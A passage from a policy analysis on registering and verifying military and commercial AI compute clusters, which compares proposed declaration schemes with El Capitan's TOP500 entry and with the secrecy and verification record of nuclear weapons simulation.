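President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. His 2026 order, number 14409, expands voluntary oversight of advanced AI models but does not introduce licensing. As of December 2026, no international register of AI clusters appears to exist, and the closest American requirement has lapsed.

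The government collected one set of declarations while the order was in force. In January 2024 the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, powerful models. This shows that large AI companies can be made to report to their own government in confidence. It is not evidence that such reports would be complete, because the bureau could survey only companies it already knew about.

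### Declaring activity as well as hardware

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes declarations that cover more than hardware. For uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, owners would declare the models, data and code involved, preferably through technology that lets other states test the claims without seeing the contents. States would have six largely independent ways to check the declarations, ranging from security features inside the chips to whistleblowers. Such a system could enforce limits on military AI, among other rules, but those limits would mean little if military clusters were exempt.

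*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that each data centre keep a registry of what its chips have done. The owner would use it to show that the unaccounted-for chip-hours were too few to have trained a forbidden model. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left the building. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train one large model together, so states might have to monitor fairly small data centres too.

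They also describe a way to declare a location without giving an address. A chip could prove roughly where it was by how quickly it answered servers around the world. This might suit a military owner who would admit to having a cluster in the country but not say which base it was on. The method would probably need new chips or an added processor, with better protection against tampering than current chips have. Inspectors, by contrast, could start counting straight away.

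### Comparison with a TOP500 entry

The table below compares these demands with El Capitan's entry in the data file by Meuer and colleagues.

| Information | Who asks for it | In El Capitan's TOP500 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Location | MIRI's draft; the 2023 order | Supplied, as a site and not a building |
| Type of chip | MIRI's draft | Supplied |
| Number of chips | MIRI's draft | Derivable from the core count |
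| Connections between chips | MIRI's draft | Network supplied by name only |
| Total computing power | The 2023 order | Supplied for 64-bit; derivable for lower precision |
| Memory | MIRI's draft, for the threshold | Derivable from the type and number of chips |
| Serial numbers | MIRI's draft | Missing |
| Spare and broken chips | MIRI's draft | Missing |
| Planned transfers of chips | MIRI's draft | Missing |
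| Plans for the next six months | The proposed US rule | Missing |
| Record of chip activity | Scher and Thiergart | Missing |
| Models, data and code | Baker and colleagues | Missing |
| Measured speed | Not a field in MIRI's register | Supplied |
| Power draw | Not a field in MIRI's register | Supplied |

MIRI's register leaves out measured speed, which the TOP500 uses to rank supercomputers. Anyone who knows the type and number of chips in a cluster can calculate its theoretical capacity without that measurement.

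Serial numbers would stop a state from showing inspectors the same chips at two sites, or from swapping declared chips for others. The TOP500 has never needed them because they have no use in a ranking. It is harder to understand why MIRI's list omits power draw, since inspectors could compare it with the declared number of chips without learning much that the owner wants to keep secret.

El Capitan is therefore a good precedent for the first six rows of the table, which describe a machine at one moment, but not for the rows that track a machine over time. Livermore publishes new figures when it chooses, and the TOP500's rules would not require it to report moving a cabinet to another building.

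### One machine, several capacities

The 2023 order asked for a cluster's "total computing power", but El Capitan has at least four such totals, depending on the arithmetic used. Each of the 45,000 chips behind its current TOP500 score can perform 62.7 trillion operations per second in 64-bit arithmetic. AMD rates the same chip at about 981 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic, about 1,960 trillion in 8-bit, and about 3,920 trillion in 8-bit with sparsity. Sparsity lets the chip skip multiplications by zero if the zeros follow a fixed pattern. Manufacturers count the skipped operations as if the chip had done them, which doubles the advertised speed.

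| Arithmetic | El Capitan's theoretical maximum, operations per second | Share of the order's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | 3% |
| 16-bit | 4.4 × 10¹⁹ | 44% |
| 8-bit | 8.8 × 10¹⁹ | 88% |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | About 180% |

A company that owned an identical machine could have concluded either that it had to report or that it did not. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* noted that the order did not specify a precision, and suggested 16-bit was the most likely choice. The uncertainty about El Capitan's chip count matters far less, because even the highest public estimate, 46,080 chips, gives only 9.0 × 10¹⁹ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, which is under the threshold.

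MIRI's draft avoids most of this ambiguity with its definition of an H100-equivalent, which is 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, without sparsity. It also gives an alternative measure, total processing performance, which multiplies the speed by the number of bits:

- One H100: 989 trillion × 16 bits = 15,824 trillion
- One MI300A: 981 trillion × 16 bits ≈ 15,690 trillion

Multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of its numbers gives the same result whether the owner quotes 16-bit or 8-bit figures, as long as the chip runs twice as fast at 8 bits. By this measure, El Capitan's chip equals 0.99 of an H100, and 45,000 of them make about 44,600 H100-equivalents.

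The alternative measure works less well for a machine built for 64-bit work. Multiplying El Capitan's 64-bit speed by 64 gives only 11,400 H100-equivalents. The draft does not specify which precision to use when the results differ, though its 16-bit definition suggests the higher figure. An owner who wanted to understate a machine's computing capacity would prefer the lower figure.

For a treaty that limits training, the 16-bit figure matters most. At half its 16-bit maximum, El Capitan would perform 10²⁴ operations, MIRI's limit for a training run, in less than 13 hours.

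### Why LineShine is only fourth at low precision

HPL-MxP, the companion benchmark on which El Capitan leads, lets the computer refine a rough low-precision solution, which the TOP500 bans in HPL. The computer factorises the table of coefficients only once, typically in 16-bit arithmetic. It then uses 64-bit arithmetic to calculate how far its solution is from satisfying the equations, estimates a correction from the low-precision factors, and repeats these two steps until the solution is accurate enough.

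For n equations, the factorisation takes about (2/3)n³ operations, while each round of correction takes a number proportional to n². With millions of equations, the chips therefore do nearly all the work at low precision. The score is HPL's standard operation count divided by the total time, including the time spent on corrections.

| Machine | HPL (exaflop/s) | HPL-MxP (exaflop/s) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
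| El Capitan | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 times |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 times |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 times |
| LineShine | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 times |

LineShine is about a fifth faster than El Capitan on HPL but less than half as fast on HPL-MxP. TOP500 attributes this to its design, which uses only general-purpose processors. The three American machines have accelerators with circuits for multiplying matrices of low-precision numbers, the operation that dominates AI training. A processor without such circuits can still handle four 16-bit numbers in the space of one 64-bit number, which would make it up to four times as fast at 16-bit precision. LineShine runs HPL-MxP 3.6 times as fast as HPL, which is close to that limit.

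The largest gain in the June 2026 results was 24.4 times, by CHIE-4, a machine owned by the Japanese company SoftBank. Its position on the TOP500 is a very poor guide to how much AI work it could do. The ranking is also a poor guide at the top of the list, where El Capitan is probably still about twice as powerful as LineShine for AI training, judging by the lower-precision results.

El Capitan's HPL-MxP result also suggests that one of its published figures is wrong. Livermore's hardware table gives the machine's theoretical maximum in 16-bit arithmetic as 18.2 exaflop/s, less than half of what AMD's figure for the chip implies. If the table were right, El Capitan would have reached 92 per cent of its maximum on HPL-MxP, but only 64 per cent on HPL. That is hard to believe, so AMD's figure is more reliable. A register that copied Livermore's figure would list El Capitan at 18,400 H100-equivalents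 instead of about 45,000, even though the laboratory had no evident wish to mislead.

### Why AI clusters are missing from the TOP500

The TOP500 list published in November 2026 has 27 new systems, which TOP500 says is the fewest ever by a wide margin. Meanwhile, companies were installing AI chips faster than ever. ITPro quotes TOP500's estimate that five large American cloud companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. El Capitan, second on the list, has about 0.3 per cent of the computing capacity of the 15.8 million H100s that Epoch AI attributes to the largest known AI data centres.

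The simplest reason for their absence is that taking part is voluntary, and the recognition that attracts national laboratories matters less to firms whose customers judge them by their AI models.

The cost of a benchmark run is a weaker explanation. At MIRI's price of about $31,000 per H100, a cluster of 100,000 contains about $3 billion of chips. If the chips last four years, running all of them for four and a half hours, as long as LineShine's run, costs roughly $400,000 in hardware. The owner must also interrupt the cluster's other work and pay engineers to tune the software, but a company that wanted the publicity could afford it.

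Commercial secrecy probably matters more. A company can announce a data centre in round numbers without revealing how many chips are working or how well they work together. A measured score would help a competitor estimate both. Microsoft still disclosed a score for Eagle, a cloud machine with H100 accelerators that is seventh on the list.

The benchmark also suits AI clusters badly, because a company that bought chips for their speed at 16 bits or fewer would be publishing a measure of what those chips do worst.

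Companies keeping their machines off the list is only part of the reason so few new systems appear on it. ITPro reports that AI companies have bought so much memory and other hardware that components have become hard to get. Research centres therefore could not build some of the supercomputers that would otherwise have been listed.

Because ownership is so concentrated, the United States could learn about most AI computing without a treaty. A law requiring five American companies to report their clusters would cover about 71 per cent of the world's capacity, if the estimate still holds. Other governments would learn nothing from the reports unless Washington shared them. The law would also miss any cluster that an army or intelligence agency owned itself.

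### Estimates from outside

Much of what the public knows about the size of AI clusters comes from outside estimates. Epoch AI makes its estimates from satellite images, building permits and company announcements. It estimates a site's power from its cooling and electrical equipment, then converts that into a number of chips.

El Capitan offers a rough test of the last step, because its size is known from other evidence. During its benchmark run it drew 29,685 kilowatts for 45,000 chips, or 660 watts per chip. Dividing the machine's maximum power of 36 megawatts by this ratio gives an estimate of 54,600 chips, about a fifth too many. Using the site's 85-megawatt supply instead gives 129,000, nearly three times the actual number. The supply is easier to learn from outside, but it also has to cover cooling and other machines.

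The type of chip is an even greater source of error. LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts. An observer who assumed that it used the same chips as El Capitan would estimate that it had 64,000 of them, which should reach about 24 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP. LineShine actually scored a third of that. An observer can tell from the power draw that a large computer is present, but can still misjudge its AI capacity by a factor of several by guessing the wrong chip.

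Estimates for commercial sites are more reliable than this example suggests, because companies often announce which chips they are buying. But the estimates are still less exact than they look. ITPro gives the combined size of Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene as 2,120,369 H100-equivalents, which nobody could have counted from outside and which presumably comes from multiplying rounder figures. An army would not announce its chip purchases, so an outsider would have to rely more on power and cooling to estimate the size of its cluster.

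Reports also differ on what Epoch's total covers. ITPro attributes the 15.8 million H100-equivalents to the biggest known data centres alone, while Tom's Hardware reports that the whole world's AI capacity exceeds 15 million. If both are right and the world total is only slightly above 15 million, Epoch has located nearly every AI chip, which is unlikely. The difference between the number of chips sold and the number that can be located would be one of the most useful figures in a register, because it limits how much computing could be in undeclared clusters.

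Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably locate those with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. These are informed guesses about finding a site rather than measuring it. Scher and Thiergart are less optimistic about finding secret data centres and would prefer to track chips from the few factories that make them.

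MIRI's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is far below what a satellite could detect. For the smaller clusters, inspectors would depend on sales records, interviews and the cooperation of the state they were checking. Scher and colleagues therefore mention a staged alternative, in which states would declare sites of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and those of more than 10,000 within the next thirty. El Capitan would fall in the second group.

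The anonymous American Cray that entered the TOP500 in 2014 would have been much harder to find from outside than El Capitan, because its 4,160 accelerators drew only about a twentieth as much power.

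## What the size of a machine reveals in weapons work and in AI

A rival learns very little about warheads from knowing that a weapons laboratory owns 45,000 chips. The same figure for a military AI cluster could be more useful, because a state's computing power limits which AI models it can build far more directly than which warheads.

### What the law keeps secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is the basis for classifying American information about nuclear weapons. The Act calls this category Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, it covers all information concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Information leaves the category only if the government declassifies or removes it. The Act gives the department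 authority over Restricted Data throughout the government (Department of Energy, 2018).

A warhead's shape, its materials and the results of simulating it clearly fall within the definition of Restricted Data. El Capitan's speed does not, on an ordinary reading, because it describes how fast a commercially available model of computer solves random equations. A lawyer could stretch the word "concerning" to cover anything a laboratory buys for weapons work, but that reading would also cover the laboratory's electricity bill. The published figure closest to meeting the definition is probably the 3,000 three-dimensional problems El Capitan can run in a day, since it describes the laboratory's own kind of calculation.

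Officials can still classify a computer's speed under a separate system, based on presidential orders, that covers national security information in general. The order that President Barack Obama signed in 2009 allowed officials to classify the capabilities of installations that relate to national security, if disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage. The size of a military AI cluster would easily fit that description. The legal distinction between a warhead and the computer that simulates it therefore does little to protect disclosure in AI, where officials would have to judge the likely damage case by case.

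### How much computing a warhead needs

In the 1990s the US government had to decide how powerful a computer American companies could sell to Russia, China and other countries without a licence. It measured their power in Mtops, or millions of theoretical operations per second. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study sponsored by the Departments of Commerce and Defense, examined the minimum computing power each military application needed.

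The size of a machine revealed very little about nuclear weapons work. The designers of the first bombs used mechanical calculators, and by 1995 a personal computer was enough for a basic design. More advanced weapons needed at least 1,500 Mtops, or 1.5 billion operations per second. El Capitan's theoretical maximum is more than a billion times as high, though the two speeds are not measured in quite the same way.

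Advanced designs also needed data from nuclear tests. Goodman and colleagues judged that without such data, and the models fitted to them, any computer then available would probably be insufficient. The codes relied partly on measurements because no computer could simulate a weapon from fundamental physics alone. A faster machine can run such a code at finer resolution, but it cannot supply missing measurements.

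The Department of Energy reached a similar conclusion in June 1998, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. The department found that a powerful computer's effect depended on the weapon's complexity and, even more, on the quality of the available test data. China stood to gain the most, especially under a test ban. Russia would gain less because it had tested so much, but could become more confident in its stockpile. India and Pakistan, which had tested weapons in May 1998, could now make better use of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 Mtops. An emerging nuclear state would probably build a weapon simple enough to design on a personal computer.

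The same machine would therefore be more useful to some owners than to others. *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?* (Prager and Córdova Carrizales, 2026) lists 715 nuclear tests for Russia and 45 for China. LineShine is faster than El Capitan on the TOP500 benchmark, but even if Chinese weapons scientists had sole use of it, its speed would not show that they understood warheads better than Livermore's scientists, who can draw on more than a thousand American tests.

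Codes and people matter as well. The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) describes a trade-off between making a model more sophisticated and exploring a large range of designs efficiently. Two laboratories with identical computers could make that choice differently and still have the same benchmark score. Computing also does not necessarily determine how fast a weapons programme proceeds. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reports that it adjusted its plans for the W87-1 warhead to fit the delayed flight schedule of the missile that will carry it.

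Conventional weapons show even more clearly how misleading a computer's speed can be. Lockheed designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on a 189-Mtops computer, but its senior computational scientists told Goodman and colleagues that 0.8 Mtops would have been just enough. An outsider who assumed that designing such an aircraft required a computer as fast as Lockheed's would have overestimated the requirement by a factor of more than 200. Companies often buy faster machines than they need because keeping engineers waiting is expensive.

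Some experts thought computing mattered more than this. The Wisconsin Project's *Designing the Third World Bomb* accepted that a country could make its first bomb without a supercomputer, but argued that a supercomputer would help it design more efficient warheads with fewer tests. Within the US government, GAO reported that the Department of Commerce considered computing power secondary for many military applications, while the Department of Defense called it an enabling technology for modern warfare. When GAO asked Commerce for its research, the department cited only the Stanford study by Goodman and colleagues. They had spent about three months on the study and interviewed the staff of only a small fraction of the roughly 700 projects they reviewed.

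Weapons laboratories did want the machines. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (1996) describes a Russian request for American computers to help maintain its stockpile, and a companion to the export-control report, GAO (1998), records that 17 computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally. This is compatible with the Stanford findings, since Goodman and colleagues also wrote that maintaining confidence in an untested stockpile required the most powerful computers available. A very large machine at a weapons laboratory suggests that its owner is trying to do without tests, an aim the United States has stated publicly for thirty years. The machine's size doesn't show how well the owner is succeeding.

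### What the laboratories gain from publicity

Victor Reis, who created the stewardship programme as an assistant secretary of energy in the 1990s, had to persuade sceptics from the start. In an interview with Los Alamos's magazine (Spivey 2020, *The architect of stockpile stewardship*), he recalled defence officials telling him that they always tested their aircraft before flying them. Reis suggested that General John Shalikashvili, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, look the laboratory directors in the eye and ask whether they could maintain the stockpile without testing. That question became the annual assessment. Reis also recalled a worry that so much questioning might lead adversaries to doubt America's commitment to deterrence.

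A well-publicised supercomputer helps answer such doubts because almost all other evidence of the programme's success is secret. NNSA officials have used El Capitan this way. Corey Hinderstein, then the agency's acting deputy administrator, called it a "pivotal next step" in keeping the stockpile reliable without underground tests, Nextgov reported. When NNSA announced the machine's first TOP500 result, it linked El Capitan to a credible nuclear deterrent and to America's technological leadership. Rob Neely of Livermore has said the machine would let his colleagues verify new W87-1 warheads without underground tests, according to The Cipher Brief's *The U.S. Has Enough Nuclear Weapons to Destroy the World*.

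The laboratory argues in its latest annual report that effective deterrence depends on the science and technology at the weapons laboratories as well as on deployed weapons. On that view, keeping El Capitan's size secret would waste some of the machine's deterrent value.

Publicity also helps the laboratories win funding and recruit staff, though officials rarely give these as reasons. Congress has to approve a $600 million computer, and first place on an international list is easy to explain to a legislator who cannot judge a simulation code. Prager and Córdova Carrizales put the stewardship programme's request for research and technology at $4.2 billion for fiscal year 2026, up from $2 billion in 2019. The programme employs about 8,100 scientists and 13,200 engineers, many of whom could earn more working on computing or AI elsewhere. An unusually fast computer is one of the few attractions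 the laboratories can show to candidates without a security clearance.

Suppliers also benefit from disclosure. Reis said that the weapons laboratories became the American computer companies' biggest customers and drove the high-performance computing industry. Lisa Su of AMD called the design of El Capitan's chip "a big bet", and the company can now cite the TOP500 when selling the chip to other buyers. If NNSA insisted on secrecy, a supplier would lose that advertising and might charge more.

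An intelligence agency with an AI cluster doesn't have to explain a test ban or convince the public to believe an annual certificate. So even if disclosure harmed the agency no more than it harms Livermore, the agency would have less reason to accept that harm.

### Does simulation weaken restraint?

Some critics think the programme behind these computers is harmful. Prager and Córdova Carrizales argue that stewardship is a way around the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which was meant to slow the improvement of nuclear weapons by limiting what states could learn from explosions. They believe the United States now learns more from experiments and simulation than it did from tests.

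Prager and Córdova Carrizales cite a 1994 warning from JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government. JASON thought other countries might see stewardship as part of an American attempt to keep developing more sophisticated weapons. Under the programme's stated strategy, no new weapons were being designed at the time. They argue that the programme's emphasis moved towards new designs from 2018, which could provoke rivals and create pressure to test those designs.

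The critics also question whether the laboratories need their typical standard of 90 per cent confidence that a warhead's yield will be within 10 per cent of the specified value. They think that no hostile government would gamble on thousands of American warheads failing, and that the deterrent therefore doesn't depend on meeting that standard. They would prefer a much smaller programme and no testing.

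The strongest reply is that the programme made it politically easier for the United States to agree to a comprehensive test ban, which even the critics accept. Reis recalled that the weapons laboratories had traditionally opposed such a ban, and his *Stockpile Stewardship and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (2004) describes stewardship as part of the policy that produced the treaty. The critics' preferred outcome depends on a president and Congress who would keep the moratorium without the laboratories' assurances. That seems unlikely to have happened in the mid-1990s, and it is no easier to imagine now that President Trump has suggested a return to testing.

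If the critics are right, El Capitan does harm mostly because it exists and is used for new warheads. Disclosing it might make the harm worse by advertising the programme to rivals, but secrecy might not help much. China never announced the large fusion laboratory it is building at Mianyang, but analysts found it in satellite images, and Prager and Córdova Carrizales now cite it as a possible sign of an arms race.

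### Computing and AI capability

Training AI models is much closer to the kind of problem the old export controls were designed for. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, the 1998 sequel to the Stanford study, gives three conditions for a useful control. One is that some important problems cannot be solved without powerful computers, or can be solved only in a severely degraded form. Training a leading AI model meets this condition, although designing a basic warhead did not.

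A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer changes them until the model is good at predicting the next token, a short piece of text. The total number of operations in a training run is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens the model trains on.

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their prediction errors:

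error = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is error that no amount of training would remove. If a developer divides computation optimally between N and D, ten times as much computation removes about 30 per cent of the rest of the error. Other researchers have since revised the exponents, but the pattern has held. No comparable relationship links a laboratory's computing speed to the quality of its warheads.

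A rival who knows the size of a cluster can therefore estimate the largest training run it could do. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents running at half its theoretical 16-bit speed would perform about 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. That is ten times the number Meta reported for training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024.

The estimate is a weaker guide to how good the resulting model would be, because developers keep finding ways to use less computation. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in about two months. The main training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, based on the published number of active parameters and tokens. That is less than a tenth of Meta's figure. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 did better on most benchmarks than Llama 3.1 405B, which had come out only five months earlier.

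A larger training run does not always produce a better model, even within one company. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, an older and generally weaker model. OpenAI had put more effort into the later stages of training, which reward a model for good answers to practice problems. Epoch expected the drop in computation to be temporary, since those stages would soon need very large amounts too.

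Size still matters as compute requirements fall. A 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the efficiency gains they could account for between 2012 and 2023 came from methods whose advantage grows with scale. The owner of a large cluster may therefore gain more from discovering such a method than the owner of a small one. Companies have acted as if this were true, and kept buying chips in huge numbers after DeepSeek's success. Some of those chips are for serving customers, so the purchases are only indirect evidence about training.

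Serving a model also depends on computing capacity. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and each additional user or automated agent needs more tokens. So a military cluster's size would limit how much AI the armed forces could use at once, as well as what they could train.

Some military AI systems are exceptions. A system that recognises vehicles in drone footage may be small enough to train on a few hundred chips, and its quality will depend heavily on how much labelled footage its developers have. Nuclear weapons work is similar, in that test data matter more than computing speed. The link between machine size and capability is strongest for large general-purpose models, whose training data are easier to get.

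In a Fox News opinion article, a technology founder who admits a business interest calls for a "strategic supercomputer" and argues that a country could outbuild and outthink its opponents "in proportion to available computing power". The scaling formula suggests otherwise, since ten times the computation still leaves about 70 per cent of the avoidable error. But his argument does show why a government might want rivals to know about a large AI cluster, since publishing its capacity could deter those who believe that computing capacity gives a country power.

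### What location, power and chip type add

Livermore's address has been public since the laboratory opened in 1952, and this has little effect on deterrence. If an enemy destroyed El Capitan during a war, the missiles would still work. The loss would matter over the following years, as scientists tried to certify ageing warheads with slower machines.

If commanders were using a military AI cluster's models to sort intelligence or plan supplies, an attack on the cluster might stop those services within minutes unless other sites could take over. A declared location would give an enemy a target, and the declared capacity would help it choose between sites. Saboteurs could also use the declared power figure to look for the substations and cooling equipment the cluster depends on.

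The type of chip shows who could cut off the supply. Owners of machines in China have had more reason to fear this than Livermore has. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The United States later tightened the rules and blocked the H800 too. Even after delivery, an owner may still depend on the supplier for spare parts and software updates. An attacker who knows the exact model can also buy one and search it for security flaws.

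Repeated declarations also reveal the growth rate. Suppose a state reports 20,000 H100-equivalents in January, 28,000 in April and 40,000 in July. A rival could project about 80,000 by the following January and speed up its own purchases. El Capitan's two TOP500 entries, a year apart, differ by less than 3 per cent in the number of chips, so the American practice offers almost no evidence about the harm of revealing rapid growth.

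These drawbacks are smaller for large sites because outsiders can already see them, and a foreign intelligence service probably knows the address before any declaration. The declaration would give it a more precise figure for the site's computing capacity, since estimates from power use can be far off. A correction might change a rival's view of which models the cluster could train, but it would hardly change the rival's list of targets.

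A rival might first learn of a cluster of a few thousand chips in an ordinary building on a military base from the declaration itself. Disclosing such a site harms the owner most, but it also helps a verifier most, because satellites are of little use in finding it.

States will also differ in what they want rivals to believe. A state with a large lead may be glad to publish it, as the United States does with El Capitan. A weaker state may prefer uncertainty, since an exact figure could show that its AI programme is smaller than its neighbours fear. Once the leaders have published, others may interpret silence as weakness, so even a voluntary register could pressure states in the middle to disclose.

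A machine's size is probably more sensitive in AI than in weapons simulation, but the difference seems manageable for large clusters. A state could reasonably conclude that El Capitan's example does not apply to small or hidden clusters.

### Exact, banded and delayed figures

A state could reveal less to its rivals by declaring a band, such as 10,000 to 30,000 H100-equivalents, instead of an exact number. Rivals would then see growth only when a cluster crossed into the next band. But an owner could add 20,000 H100-equivalents to a site at the bottom of the band, and its declaration would still be true. At half their theoretical speed, those added chips would perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit on a training run in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 28 hours. Bands that wide might suit an agreement that covers only the very largest clusters, but not one with a limit so low.

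A state could also delay disclosure, as the United States has done for nuclear weapons themselves. In November 2004, the government declassified the number of strategic nuclear warheads it had deployed on 31 December 2003, according to an index of declassification documents kept by the Federation of American Scientists. The figure was more than ten months old but still informative, because warhead numbers change slowly. If a state doubled its AI capacity every year, a figure of the same age would be only about 55 per cent of its current capacity.

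An inspector could not use a late declaration to stop a training run that took a day or a month, but investigators could compare the declaration with purchase records and electricity use from the same period to help expose a lie. To keep a state from adjusting the figure with hindsight, negotiators could require the state to hand over an encrypted declaration at the time and release the key later.

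A state could also publish an exact national total without listing the sites. This would hide the targets and still give rivals a fair idea of its overall strength. But an inspector who counted the chips in one building would have no site figure to check the count against.

| Declaration | What it hides from a rival | What a verifier loses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact and current, by site | Nothing about size or growth | Nothing |
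| Current, in bands | Growth within a band | The ability to detect extra chips within a band |
| Exact, ten months late | Current size and recent growth | The chance to stop a violation in time |
| Exact national total | The size and location of each site | A figure to check during a visit to one site |

Negotiators could combine these options by giving inspectors exact current figures and everyone else ranges or delayed totals, if the state trusted the inspectors to keep the exact figures confidential.

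The American government has published exact figures for its El Capitan supercomputer, which reveal little about the country's nuclear warheads, but it released the number of warheads as a single total after a delay. If the size of an AI cluster is a fairly good guide to military strength, its owner will probably want to treat that figure more like the warhead count than like a TOP500 score.

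## Why declared capacity does not show what an AI cluster is used for

Even an exact, current capacity figure for a military AI cluster would not show what the cluster computes. This does not matter for El Capitan, because no agreement limits what the United States may simulate on it, so no other state has to check its workload. But an AI agreement might limit training itself, and other states would then need to know what a cluster is running, which is the information the weapons laboratories keep secret about their own machines.

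### The test ban and simulation

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", according to the Centre for International Law's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996). The article containing this ban doesn't mention computers. The United States signed the treaty in 1996, but the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) notes that it is still not in force.

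The US government's analysis of the treaty, available as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*, lists computer modelling first among the activities the ban does not affect. On this reading, the laboratories may even design and produce weapons to maintain the stockpile, as long as they cause no nuclear explosion. In 1998 Lord Kennet asked whether the British government had been aware that the United States would go on simulating explosions. Baroness Symons replied that the government knew, when it ratified the treaty, that the Americans intended to maintain their stockpile by means the treaty did not prohibit (Hansard (1998)).

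During negotiations on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), Indonesia proposed banning computer simulations and laboratory fusion experiments that could help weapons designers (Schaper 1997, *Test simulations and the scope of the CTBT*). Civilian scientists do similar research, and states without nuclear weapons would never have agreed to give it up, so the proposal's supporters withdrew it to keep the talks going. The negotiators also rejected a ban on preparing for a test, partly because it would have been too complicated and costly to verify.

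They agreed to ban nuclear explosions, which outsiders can detect from a distance. An explosion shakes the ground and may release radioactive gas, and monitoring stations in other countries can pick up both. The treaty requires its verification body to work as unintrusively as possible and to request only the information it needs, so the body has no reason to ask what El Capitan calculates. An AI training run gives off little besides heat, so a rule about training would be harder to check from a distance.

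The newer Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, may cover simulated tests. Its members promise never to develop or test nuclear weapons, and Evans (2020) concludes in *Remedying the limitations of the CTBT?* that the word "develop" covers simulated tests better than "test" does. No nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations or has joined since, so the treaty does not bind the owners of weapons-laboratory supercomputers like El Capitan.

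### Iran's promise not to simulate

States once agreed to limit what a country could calculate. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran promised not to design, develop, acquire or use computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices, according to *Annex 1 Nuclear Related Commitments*, published by the European Union's diplomatic service.

The International Atomic Energy Agency had to verify this promise, but its head, Yukiya Amano, admitted in 2017 that "our tools are limited", because Iran had not agreed to submit declarations about these activities as it had for others. Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work* considered the criticism exaggerated, but accepted that the agency would inspect in response to evidence of cheating rather than regularly. Blanc (2017), in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T*, replied to critics that the agency reportedly believed its existing powers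 covered 90 to 95 per cent of the task.

The evidence would have had to come mainly from intelligence services, and computing leaves little for them to find. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T* calls weapons-related modelling easy to disguise with cover stories. Access to a suspect site could also take up to 24 days under the deal's procedure, which is more than enough time to delete files, although traces of uranium can survive that long.

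Brookings pointed out that the ban in the Iranian case was nearly total, so any sign of the banned work would have been a serious breach. A limit on the size of AI training runs would lack this advantage, because an inspector who found a cluster training a model would still have to establish how large the run was. Blanc opposed a detailed list of suspicious equipment because it might in effect permit anything just below the specified limits, and a limit on training runs has the same weakness.

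AI is easier to monitor in another way. A personal computer is enough to design a basic warhead, so a register of large machines would have been useless against Iran. A register of AI clusters would at least show which sites were too small to train a large model. When the nuclear deal expired on 18 October 2025, Iran said it was no longer bound by it (Oelofse, 2025, *Iran says it's no longer bound by nuclear deal limits*).

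### Two laboratories with the same entry

If two government laboratories each bought a copy of El Capitan, and one used it to simulate warheads while the other trained a large language model, their TOP500 entries would be identical except for the names and towns. Both would list the same core count and give "Research" as the area of use, so readers could not tell from these details which machine was used for weapons work.

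The declared numbers don't show whether a machine is used for warhead simulation or AI, because both machines were scored on solving the same kind of random equations. The owner's name helps only if readers already know what the owner does, and a defence ministry could do either. The type of chip would help if the second laboratory had bought a different one, such as Nvidia's B300, which is too slow in 64-bit arithmetic to be a sensible choice for warhead simulation. But it bought the same chip that El Capitan uses, which is good at both jobs.

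An observer could look beyond the list, at job advertisements or scientific papers. These would show what kinds of expert each laboratory employs, but not what its machine ran on a particular night. The observer would have to rely on what the owners said, and the second laboratory could claim to be simulating warheads, which would be hard to challenge because the work is secret.

The example is artificial because it gives each laboratory only one job. A real owner can use the same cluster to simulate warheads and to train AI models. The American weapons laboratories already combine simulation with AI.

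### AI inside the weapons laboratories

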